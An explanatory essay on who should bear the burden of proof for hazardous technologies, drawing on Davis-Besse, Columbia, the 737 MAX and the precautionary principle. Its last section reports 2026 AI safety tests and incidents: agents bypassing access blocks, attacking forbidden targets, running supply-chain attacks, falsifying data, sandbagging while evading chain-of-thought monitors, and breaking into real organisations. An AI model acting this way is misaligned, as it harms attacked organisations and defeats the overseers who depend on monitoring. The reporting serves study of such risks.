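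It is also unclear how much the estimate influenced the decision. One official told GAO that he had not used it, while others had relied on it heavily. Another had favoured a shutdown because he thought there was too little data to show that a nozzle failure was unlikely enough. His view fits a rule that puts the burden of proof on the operator.

### Columbia and the missing pictures

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. According to Spaceflight Now, analysts asked for images of Columbia in orbit because they had no clear pictures of the impact and had never seen such a large piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. NASA's managers did not obtain the images. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board.

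Engineers normally had to show that a shuttle was safe to fly. After foam struck Columbia's wing on its last mission, they had to show that the strike was dangerous before managers would seek images of the wing, which were the best way to find out. The Davis-Besse staff faced a similar problem, but the images would have cost far less than closing a power plant.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers set aside engineers' concerns because they believed foam could not damage the shuttle and because they needed to keep to the schedule. Foam had also struck a shuttle a few months earlier, and managers had kept the shuttles flying while they tried to finish part of the International Space Station on time. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the board counted eight missed opportunities during the 16-day flight.

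NASA had safety staff whose job was to challenge such beliefs. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that these staff often accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support, even when they had tools for a fuller assessment. A safety department therefore keeps the burden of proof on those who want to continue only if it insists on seeing their evidence.

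### The 737 MAX after the first crash

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered its flight control software, MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then estimated that the MAX fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years if Boeing did not change MCAS. House Democrats published this estimate in December 2019, according to Good Morning America.

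The FAA did not ground the aircraft. In November 2018, it had issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to update the flight manual with instructions for dealing with such a failure, as an interim measure while Boeing worked on a software change. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts that a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, less than five months after the first, killing 157 people.

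Fifteen crashes in 45 years is an average of one every three years, which gives about a 13 percent chance of at least one crash in five months. The FAA's estimate would have implied a lower chance for those months because the fleet was still small. As at Davis-Besse, a high long-term risk looked much smaller over a short delay. But the delay was acceptable only if the interim measure worked, which depended on how quickly pilots could recognise the failure and respond.

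The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and assumed that pilots would react quickly. In February 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety told two members of Congress that the first crash was a "one off" and blamed poor pilot performance.

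### What moves the burden

In all three cases, past safe operation encouraged organisations to ask for proof of danger, although a clean record is weak evidence against a rare failure. NASA had flown safely after earlier foam strikes, and the FAA's safety chief treated the first MAX crash as an exception. At Davis-Besse, the good record also led the regulator to collect less new evidence. The NRC rated FirstEnergy a "good performer" in the years when acid was probably eating into the reactor head, and GAO found that this led to fewer inspections and fewer questions about the plant.

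The drawbacks of stopping were also much easier to see than the risk of continuing. FirstEnergy told the NRC about the expense of an extra shutdown, the possible effect on Ohio's winter electricity supply and the extra radiation inspectors would receive. Special equipment was also scarce, and one NRC engineer thought there were only two sets in the country. Bell concluded that the delay was largely due to a desire to reduce the company's costs. Meserve denied this and said the agency considered costs only after it was satisfied about safety. GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute Bell's claim, but the staff acknowledged that costs had influenced their original choice of 31 December.

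NRC staff had chosen that date because it was the end of the year and gave operators time to arrange inspections. The commissioners' assistants soon asked why the plant could run safely on 31 December but not a few days later, and the staff had no good answer. By the agency's estimate, one more day added a risk of about 1 in 7 million, so a deadline on any date would have looked arbitrary. The staff ended up having to defend their date, when FirstEnergy should have had to justify a later one. An agency can reduce this problem by saying from the start that a deadline is a practical limit on how long an operator may run without evidence.

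Both regulators also depended on the companies for evidence. For more than ten years, FirstEnergy had delayed a modification that would have made the reactor head easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost, so its staff had to look through openings of 5 by 7 inches. The NRC stressed that it has to rely on operators for complete and accurate information, and that its task force had found inconsistencies in what FirstEnergy submitted. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the older 737. Boeing therefore stood to lose money if tests showed that pilots needed substantial extra training.

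### How much of the criticism is hindsight?

Some of the criticism of the NRC relies on hindsight, mainly the criticism about the hole. The staff were looking for cracks that could eject a nozzle, and understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean boric acid off the head. The six similar reactors had small, dry deposits and no corrosion of the head. Given that evidence, it would have been surprising if the staff had predicted a hole right through the steel.

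The danger was not new. GAO reports that two operators found significant corrosion on their reactor heads in 1987, and that an industry study that year found that boric acid could eat away up to four inches of steel a year. According to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry and the agency judged in 1993 that leaking nozzles were unlikely to cause extensive damage to the head because operators would detect the leaks first.

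The NRC had reason to doubt that assumption at the time. Its limit for unidentified leaks was one gallon a minute, but FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the hole had leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, one fortieth of the limit. By 1993, NRC staff had recognised that the industry would be prudent to consider better ways to detect small leaks, but the agency did not require them. NRC inspectors at Davis-Besse also knew before the shutdown about boric acid on the reactor head and clogged air filters, but did not realise what these could mean.

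Much of the other criticism would be valid even if the reactor head had been sound. The NRC would still have changed the question between the votes, accepted promises it did not fully understand and failed to record its reasons. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critical account of the case, also objects that the staff spent much longer deliberating over the order than over the compromise that replaced it. In the other two cases, the warnings came before the accidents. The analysts asked for pictures while Columbia was still in orbit, and the FAA made its estimate before the second MAX crash.

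These cases do not show how often the burden reverses, because investigators studied them after something had gone badly wrong. NRC officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. Some of those decisions may have rested on equally weak evidence without anyone finding out, and others may have been sound. Estimating how common the problem is would require reviewing a random sample of decisions, including those in which nothing went wrong.

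## When is it worth making the company carry the burden?

It is worth making the company carry the burden of proof when continuing to use the technology by mistake would do far more harm than stopping by mistake, and the company can afford a test that would help show which choice is right. If no such test exists, the burden is in effect a ban, and the case for it depends on how likely the harm seems and how much people would lose by stopping.

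### When to continue, stop or test

If everyone knew the probability of harm, nobody would need a burden of proof. Stopping would be right whenever

probability of harm × loss > benefit of continued use

In the gas pipe example, a bad seam is one that would rupture within ten years at the present pressure. Suppose a rupture would cost $200 million in deaths, injuries and burned homes. Lowering the pressure would prevent it, but would cost the company and its customers $10 million over the decade. The pressure should come down if the chance that the seam is bad is above 10/200, or 5 percent.

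The threshold is this low because one error costs much more than the other. Lowering the pressure on a sound seam wastes $10 million, while leaving a bad seam at full pressure costs $190 million more than lowering the pressure would have.

The same figures determine the standard of proof. A company that must show the seam will hold should have to make the judge 95 percent sure. If a rupture cost only $20 million, the threshold would be 50 percent, and the ordinary civil standard would be enough.

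A burden of proof is a default for when nobody knows which side of the threshold the probability is on, but often someone can find out. Suppose a $1 million test shows for certain whether the seam is bad, so the company lowers the pressure only if it is. If the chance of a bad seam is *p*, the expected cost of testing is 1 + 10*p* million dollars. The table gives the expected cost of each option in millions of dollars.

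| Chance that the seam is bad | Keep the pressure | Lower the pressure | Test first | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.2 | 10 | 1.01 | Keep the pressure |
| 1 percent | 2 | 10 | 1.1 | Test |
| 5 percent | 10 | 10 | 1.5 | Test |
| 30 percent | 60 | 10 | 4 | Test |
| 95 percent | 190 | 10 | 10.5 | Lower the pressure |

Testing costs less than keeping the pressure when *p* is above 1/190, or about 0.5 percent, and less than lowering the pressure when *p* is below 90 percent. The test is most valuable when *p* is 5 percent, and even then it is worth no more than $9.5 million.

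Real tests are imperfect. If this one missed one bad seam in ten, it would be worth running only when *p* was between about 0.6 and 31 percent. Above 31 percent, the company should lower the pressure without testing first, because the test might miss a bad seam.

These thresholds suggest a two-step rule. The regulator would first have to produce evidence that the chance of a bad seam is above roughly 0.5 percent. The company would then have to lower the pressure unless it could show that the chance is below 5 percent. US pesticide law divides the burden of proof similarly.

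Expected costs leave out people's dislike of large losses. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) compares a certain loss of $20 with a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs slightly less on average, at $19.80, but he says most people would choose the certain loss. A government that shared this preference would lower the pressure at some probability below 5 percent.

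### Why the company should pay for the test

The calculation shows when a test is worth its cost, but not who should pay. Leventhal put the burden on pesticide makers because they have the relevant information, or should have it. Sunstein cites a similar argument from Jonathan Wiener, another legal scholar. Wiener warns that shifting the burden can lead to too much regulation, but still supports doing so because whoever proposes an activity is best able to generate the information. The gas company has the pipe's records and can schedule a test for a week when demand is low. A regulator would need the company's help to run the test itself.

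The company also gains from the pipe without bearing the whole loss if it ruptures. Suppose its assets and insurance would cover only $50 million of the damage, while it would bear the full $10 million cost of lower pressure. If nobody requires a test, testing saves the company money only when *p* is above 2.5 percent. Between 0.5 and 2.5 percent, the test is worthwhile for the town and the company together but not for the company alone.

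If the company carries the burden, it loses $10 million unless it tests. It therefore has reason to test at any *p* below 90 percent, even if it could never pay for the damage. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) argues that shifting the burden sends a clear message that firms must research the risks of their products before harm occurs. Shifting the burden doesn't ensure that the research is good, as the REACH dossiers and the Nimrod safety case showed, so someone independent still has to check it.

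### Losses that nobody can undo

A third argument for making the company carry the burden is that some losses are permanent. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wild area when development is irreversible and people may later learn how much the area is worth. They found that preserving the area has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value, because people can decide later with better information. This is true even if people are not averse to risk.

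Suppose that developing a valley would bring a net gain of $60 million if the valley is ordinary and a net loss of $40 million if it contains rare species. Both are equally likely, so developing at once has an expected gain of $10 million. A one-year survey would show whether the valley contains rare species, but the delay would cost $5 million. An owner who waits for the survey and develops only if the valley is ordinary has an expected gain of $25 million, which is half of $60 million, less the $5 million cost of the delay. Waiting a year without learning anything would leave an expected gain of only $5 million, so the chance to learn is worth $20 million.

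According to the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn. All three are present when the gas company lowers the pressure and then tests the seam. Nobody can undo a rupture, but the company can raise the pressure again after a good result. If the company has no plan to test, lowering the pressure still reduces the danger but has no option value. A moratorium on a new technology also lacks option value if nobody does research while it lasts.

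A restriction can also have irreversible costs. The OECD mentions spending on equipment that has only one use. If a company dismantles a plant and its skilled staff leave, a favourable test result a year later may come too late. Option value is therefore a much stronger argument for temporary restrictions than for permanent closure.

### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to make this kind of caution a general rule, but its versions differ on who has to prove what. In the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This version lets a regulator act on incomplete evidence, but it does not require a company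 to prove anything.

The Wingspread statement does move the burden. In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met in Wisconsin and agreed that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public. The statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment but does not specify what the proponent must show. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, refers in its account, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), to vouching for an activity's "harmlessness", a standard no gas company could meet even with a perfect seam.

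The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) leaves the burden of proof to be decided case by case. European law already required companies to show that drugs, pesticides and food additives were safe before selling them. For most other products, consumers or public authorities might have to show the danger. The Commission allowed the EU to shift the burden to the company for a particular product, but rejected doing so as a general rule.

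The Commission also set conditions for any precautionary measure. Officials should start with a scientific evaluation and compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. They should not aim for zero risk, and they should review the measure as the science develops. They may also make the company responsible for producing the missing evidence. This fits Arrow and Fisher's reasoning well because the company then has a duty to learn more while the restriction lasts.

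Wingspread's version of the precautionary principle seems unusual. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), most experts agree that the principle does not call for specific measures such as bans or a reversed burden of proof.

Richard Stewart, a law professor whom Sunstein cites, distinguishes four versions by what they require when an activity might cause substantial harm. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the pipe.

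| Version | Requirement | What it could mean for the pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty does not rule out regulation | The regulator may lower the pressure without proving that the seam will split |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | The pressure stays well below any at which similar seams have split |
| Best available technology | Use the best technology unless supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | The company installs the best valves and monitoring unless it shows that the seam is sound |
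| Prohibitory | Stop the activity unless supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | The gas stops until the company shows that the seam is sound |

The penalty for failing to meet the burden of proof matters as much as who carries it. The company carries it in both of the last two versions, but closing would cost the company much more than installing new valves.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

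Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever a risk is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. In his view, this version gives no guidance because regulation also creates risks, so the principle would forbid every option, including inaction.

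His examples come from many fields. Long drug trials protect patients from harmful medicines but delay useful ones. A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal. The head of the EPA worried that a strict limit on arsenic would force some water suppliers to close, and that their customers would then dig wells containing even more arsenic. The Soviet Union relocated 400,000 people after the Chernobyl accident, and nobody compared the radiation they avoided with the anxiety, depression and suicides that the move might cause.

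Sunstein thinks the strong principle seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they worry more about what a new technology might destroy than they think about what it might provide. They also tend to assume that nature is benign.

One reply to Sunstein is that few official texts go as far as the version of the precautionary principle he attacks. Even the Wingspread statement requires people to examine the alternatives, including no action. Sunstein believes his definition matches what many enthusiasts for the principle want, but a regulator can put the burden of proof on the company without adopting their whole position.

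Sachs proposed a more limited burden. He would replace the 1976 US chemicals law with a licensing system in which manufacturers had to show that their products posed no significant risks. That is far less demanding than showing no risk at all, and a manufacturer with good evidence could keep selling its products.

This reply leaves out substitutes. As Huber argued about screening, requiring a licence only for new chemicals could keep out some that are safer than those already in use. Putting the same burden on old chemicals would help, but it would require much more testing. Before removing a product from the market, the regulator should at least find out what people will use instead.

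Sunstein's objection is strongest against bans and much weaker against a duty to test. Asking for a $1 million seam test creates some risks, such as a few days without gas, but these are small compared with a rupture. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Making the company pay for the research would fit this approach.

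### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

Japan provides unusually detailed evidence about the risks of stopping the use of a technology. A tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. By May 2012, every reactor in the country had stopped. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how many people died because they used less heating. They used monthly data for 2007 to 2014 from 21 large cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. Electricity prices had been similar across the country before the accident, then diverged because some regions had depended on nuclear power much more than others. By the end of 2014, prices had risen 38 percent in the Tokyo region, where reactors had supplied 28 percent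 of electricity, and 15 percent in Chugoku, where they had supplied 3 percent. These differences helped the researchers separate the effect of prices from changes that affected the whole country.

They estimated the effect in three steps:

- When prices rose by 10 percent, households used about 3 percent less electricity.
- Each extra hour below freezing raised the death rate by 0.028 percent, compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C.
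- A 10 percent price rise increased the effect of each freezing hour by about another 0.01 percent.

The researchers applied these results to the actual price rises and estimated 320 extra deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. If the rest of Japan responded the same way, the national total was more than 4,500. For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The closures may therefore have killed more than three times as many people as the accident.

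The national figure is uncertain, partly because most of it is extrapolated from the large cities. World oil prices also rose in these years, so the closures may not have caused the whole price increase. More seriously, the total counts only the hours below freezing. Between 0 and 4°C, higher prices appeared to reduce deaths slightly. That estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the cities had about five times as many hours in this range as below freezing. Taken at face value, the reduction in this range would more than cancel the increase in deaths below freezing.

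*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, an early version of the paper, suggested in its abstract that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. The version revised in 2022 still makes this comparison, but not in its abstract.

The study measures the harm from closing the reactors, but not the harm from accidents that closing them might prevent. If the closures cost 4,500 lives in four years, they would save lives overall only if they prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima about every 15 months. If the true toll were a tenth of the estimate, the closures would have to prevent one about every 12 years. This comparison leaves out the land that people had to abandon and the cost of cleaning it up, which favour closure, and air pollution from fossil fuels, which favours keeping the reactors running.

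Japan closed its reactors after a severe accident, so its experience is weak evidence of how often a regulator should suspect a technology that has had no such accident. But it does show that a shutdown can kill people by raising their electricity bills. Helping poorer households pay for heating would probably have prevented some of those deaths while the reactors stayed closed. Regulators could also have staggered when companies had to show that their plants were safe, so that fewer were closed at once.

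### Useful products, small firms and impossible evidence

The calculation already includes the cost of losing a useful product, as the benefit of continued use. That benefit is a good reason to keep the gas flowing until the test, but a poor reason to skip the test. If lower pressure left part of the town without heat and cost $60 million instead of $10 million, the threshold for lowering the pressure would rise from 5 to 30 percent, but the $1 million test would be worth running at any probability between about 0.7 and 98 percent.

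Small firms have a stronger complaint, because a test can cost as much for a small pipe as for a large one. If running at full pressure is worth only $800,000 to a firm, it will lower the pressure rather than pay $1 million for a test, even if the seam is almost certainly sound. A larger competitor with more customers would pay for the test and keep running at full pressure. Firms with the same type of seam could share the cost of research, or the government could pay part of it. Exempting small firms would be harder to justify, because a rupture in a small firm's pipe can kill just as many people.

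Sometimes a company can't get the evidence, however much it spends. Hathcock (2000), in *The Precautionary Principle*, objected that applying the principle to new food ingredients had led to an impossible demand for proof of safety. He worked for the Council for Responsible Nutrition, an industry body, so he had an interest in the outcome, but he was right that nobody can prove a product will never cause harm. A rule can avoid this problem by setting a limit on the risk, as Sachs proposed.

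Even a limit may be impossible to verify. No company can test software long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The side that carries the burden then loses whether or not the software is safe, so by assigning the burden the regulator chooses between a ban and an exemption. It should make that choice openly, using its best estimates of the probability of harm, the size of the loss and the benefit of the technology. It may also be able to change how the technology is used so that weaker evidence is enough, as British nuclear regulators did when they required a separate backup for safety software.

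### When each side has the better case

The case for putting the burden on the company is strongest when there is specific evidence of a hazard that could do severe, permanent harm, and the company can test for it at little cost compared with the benefit of continued use. The Pegasus pipeline fit this description well after eleven of its seams broke in tests. ExxonMobil controlled the pipe and the evidence, and a spill could do far more damage than another test would.

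Leaving the burden with the regulator makes more sense when the evidence is only a vague suspicion, or when the harm would be small and easy to repair. The same is true when no affordable test could settle the question and withdrawing the technology would hurt people who have no substitute for it. Without such a test, a company required to prove safety could do little except close.

When a product is both dangerous and hard to replace, the regulator can set a deadline for the company's evidence, as NHTSA did with Takata, and decide separately what happens in the meantime. Suppose the gas company needs a year to prepare its test, and lowering the pressure for that year would cost about $1 million. If the chance of a rupture within ten years is 5 percent, a year at full pressure also has an expected cost of about $1 million, so either choice is reasonable. If the chance is 30 percent, the expected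 cost is about $7 million, and the company should lower the pressure before it starts preparing.

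## Which hazards of AI systems are known before they cause serious harm?

Testers have found three kinds of hazard in the most capable AI systems: dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-protected computers; actions outside the assigned task; and reasoning that has become harder to monitor. Outside testing, AI systems broke into the computers of real organisations in 2026. The published accounts of those break-ins describe exposed data and repair work, but no deaths or damage on a mass scale.

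### Breaking into hardened systems

OpenAI rates its models against danger thresholds that it wrote itself. A model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was OpenAI's first model to reach this level. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "High".

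Astra scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. Descriptions of those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on that test too, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

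It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. One successful attack is enough to prove that the model can attack that target. The model may still have the ability after a hundred failed attempts if the testers gave it too little time or poor instructions.

Testers can still disagree about how much an ability matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, scores the model at 100 percent for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for Sol, but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify how well protected a hardened system must be, so the company has some freedom to decide when a model crosses the threshold.

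The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Another model, Sol, never succeeded. A model with a true success rate below about 78 percent would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

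These runs were easier than a real attack. A setup error gave both models access to internal systems from the start, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

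### Helping novices in a laboratory

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, has similar levels for help with chemical and biological weapons. It is harder to tell how much a model's knowledge of biology would help someone who wants to misuse it. In December 2025 the British government claimed that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*).

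Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, published in February, of how much AI helps novices. AI did not significantly help them on the trial's main measure of success. This is better evidence than a model's exam score, because the trial measured what people achieved with the model.

But a nonsignificant result does not prove that AI gave no help. Suppose 5 percent of novices can finish a difficult task without AI and 10 percent can with it. A trial with 100 people in each group would have only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference. The actual trial also came out seven months before Astra, and a result for novices doesn't show how much a model could help a trained biologist.

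A model with internet access can carry out every step of a cyberattack itself, while work in biology requires someone to handle the cells and equipment. Success in a realistic hacking test therefore seems a much better guide to real danger than success in a biology exam.

### Actions outside the task

An AI agent is a model that can use software tools and work through many steps on its own, so it can do things its user never asked for. Tests in 2026 found a good deal of harmful or spontaneous behaviour, although in December 2025 AISI had reported none in the models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

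OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a test in which an agent is blocked while working on a task, for example by an error message denying access. Another model, Sol, looked for a way around the block in 64 percent of runs, compared with 19 percent for Astra. In a second test, OpenAI gave agents extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier target nearby that they were not authorized to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none.

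OpenAI also took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of a coding agent and had each model redo the last step in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one case, the user wanted to know why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. At Astra's rate of about one flag in 1,600 tasks, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags.

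AISI's test gave a much worse result for Astra. AISI put the model in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models generated the responses, so Astra could not reach a real system. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means slipping harmful code into software that other people use. Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

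The instructions made a large difference. OpenAI counted such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the task did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the task ruled out the internet more clearly. The first rate is only 12 percent, so AISI's result also seems to depend on which runs it included or what it counted as an attack. Even at the lower rate, 700 agents working separately on such tasks would make about three attacks.

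Astra often asked for permission first. It got an automatic reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and it sometimes went ahead as if a person had approved, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

Apollo Research, which had worked with OpenAI on deception in models in 2025, spent three days testing Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When a human asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims.

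| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a way around a warning | 64 percent | 19 percent | OpenAI |
| Attacks a planted target outside its task | 55.4 percent | 0 percent | OpenAI |
| Falsifies data in Apollo's research task | 36 percent | 0.17 percent | OpenAI |
| Completes a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3 percent | 29.2 percent | Help Net Security |

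The planted-target test and AISI's test both combine a hard hacking problem with a forbidden shortcut, but Astra and Sol rank in opposite order on them. OpenAI reports that it did not build training exercises to match its own test, yet Astra's restraint towards one kind of forbidden target still did not carry over to another. Someone who saw only the planted-target test would have concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to attack a forbidden target.

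Another problem is that models often recognise tests. In 50.6 percent of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. If Astra noticed a random half of the tests and behaved well in all of those, its true rate of falsifying data would be about twice the measured rate, or 0.34 percent, still far below Sol's. But the true rate could be higher, because Astra may be most likely to notice a test in the cases where it would otherwise falsify data, and it may notice tests without mentioning them in its reasoning. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour, from such a short period of testing, were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

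### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Models like Astra write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI uses another model to check this reasoning and the agent's actions for misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's because it tends to be shorter and to leave out evidence the monitor needs.

Astra can also control what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI gave models exam questions with unusual instructions for their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. When the reasoning was of similar length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 1.7 percent. In one example, Astra was told to think about something else, and its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk before it answered a history question correctly. A model that can do this on request might be able to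 produce innocent-looking reasoning while it does something harmful.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without alerting monitors designed to catch this. It was much less successful in simulated sabotage of OpenAI's own systems, where almost no attempt both worked and escaped a sensitive monitor that saw its actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI's regular monitoring system sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority level, which alerts the security team. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so harmful plans that need a lot of written reasoning should still be visible.

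There is less evidence that models hide their reasoning without being told to. OpenAI mentions some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring just because it knew about the monitor. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats a claim by Axios's unnamed sources that some unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning.

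Harder monitoring is an indirect hazard because it makes other hazards harder to find, just as defects were harder to find in the old San Bruno pipe that could not take an inspection tool. It also weakens some of the evidence that Astra is safer than Sol. OpenAI judged the replayed staff tasks using the models' chains of thought, so part of the fall from 73 serious flags to 34 may be because Astra's reasoning revealed less. The planted-target test doesn't have this problem, since it counts attacks.

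### Break-ins at real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents that were not supposed to have internet access. Most ran on an unreleased prototype and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents got past the controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one.

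Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its side three days later. The attack exposed some private data and credentials, but OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that about 700 agents took part and that Hugging Face's security team needed two weeks to deal with the consequences. volny.centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that OpenAI rejects the allegations as presented.

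Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests because a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files.

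AISI also had an incident in late July. Across 122 test runs, it found 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, some of them against real people. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and attempted a supply-chain attack on a real project. The attempts failed and AISI knew of no harm, according to its technical paper, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog.

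These events are all precursors, though some stopped earlier than others. In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

The number of precursors is unclear because companies and reporters count different things. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers OpenAI's first disclosures under a new framework. California's lawsuit alleges at least 80 cases at OpenAI alone. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Without shared reporting rules like those for nuclear plants, we cannot tell from these figures whether dangerous events are becoming more frequent.

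The case closest to mass harm is an attack on Britain's benefits department in late 2026. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* describes it as AI-assisted and reports that millions of claimants still could not use many online services on the fifth day. The government had not named a culprit. If people used AI as a tool, the attack is evidence of harm from dangerous abilities but not from agents acting outside their tasks. Investigators traced November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator to ordinary technical faults, though some people had suspected AI in those cases too.

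### How well do the tests predict harm?

GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked OpenAI's planted target and had also taken part in the Hugging Face attack, which is the best evidence that these tests reflect how models behave outside them. But OpenAI designed its test after that attack and used the same kind of problem, so some similarity was to be expected. AISI also based its supply-chain test on earlier incidents. Both tests are useful for checking whether a new model repeats a known failure, but neither predicted the original failure.

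Reassuring results have been a poor guide to how later models would behave. Seven months after AISI reported no harmful or spontaneous behaviour, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. AISI now describes how to detect new kinds of failure as an urgent and open technical question.

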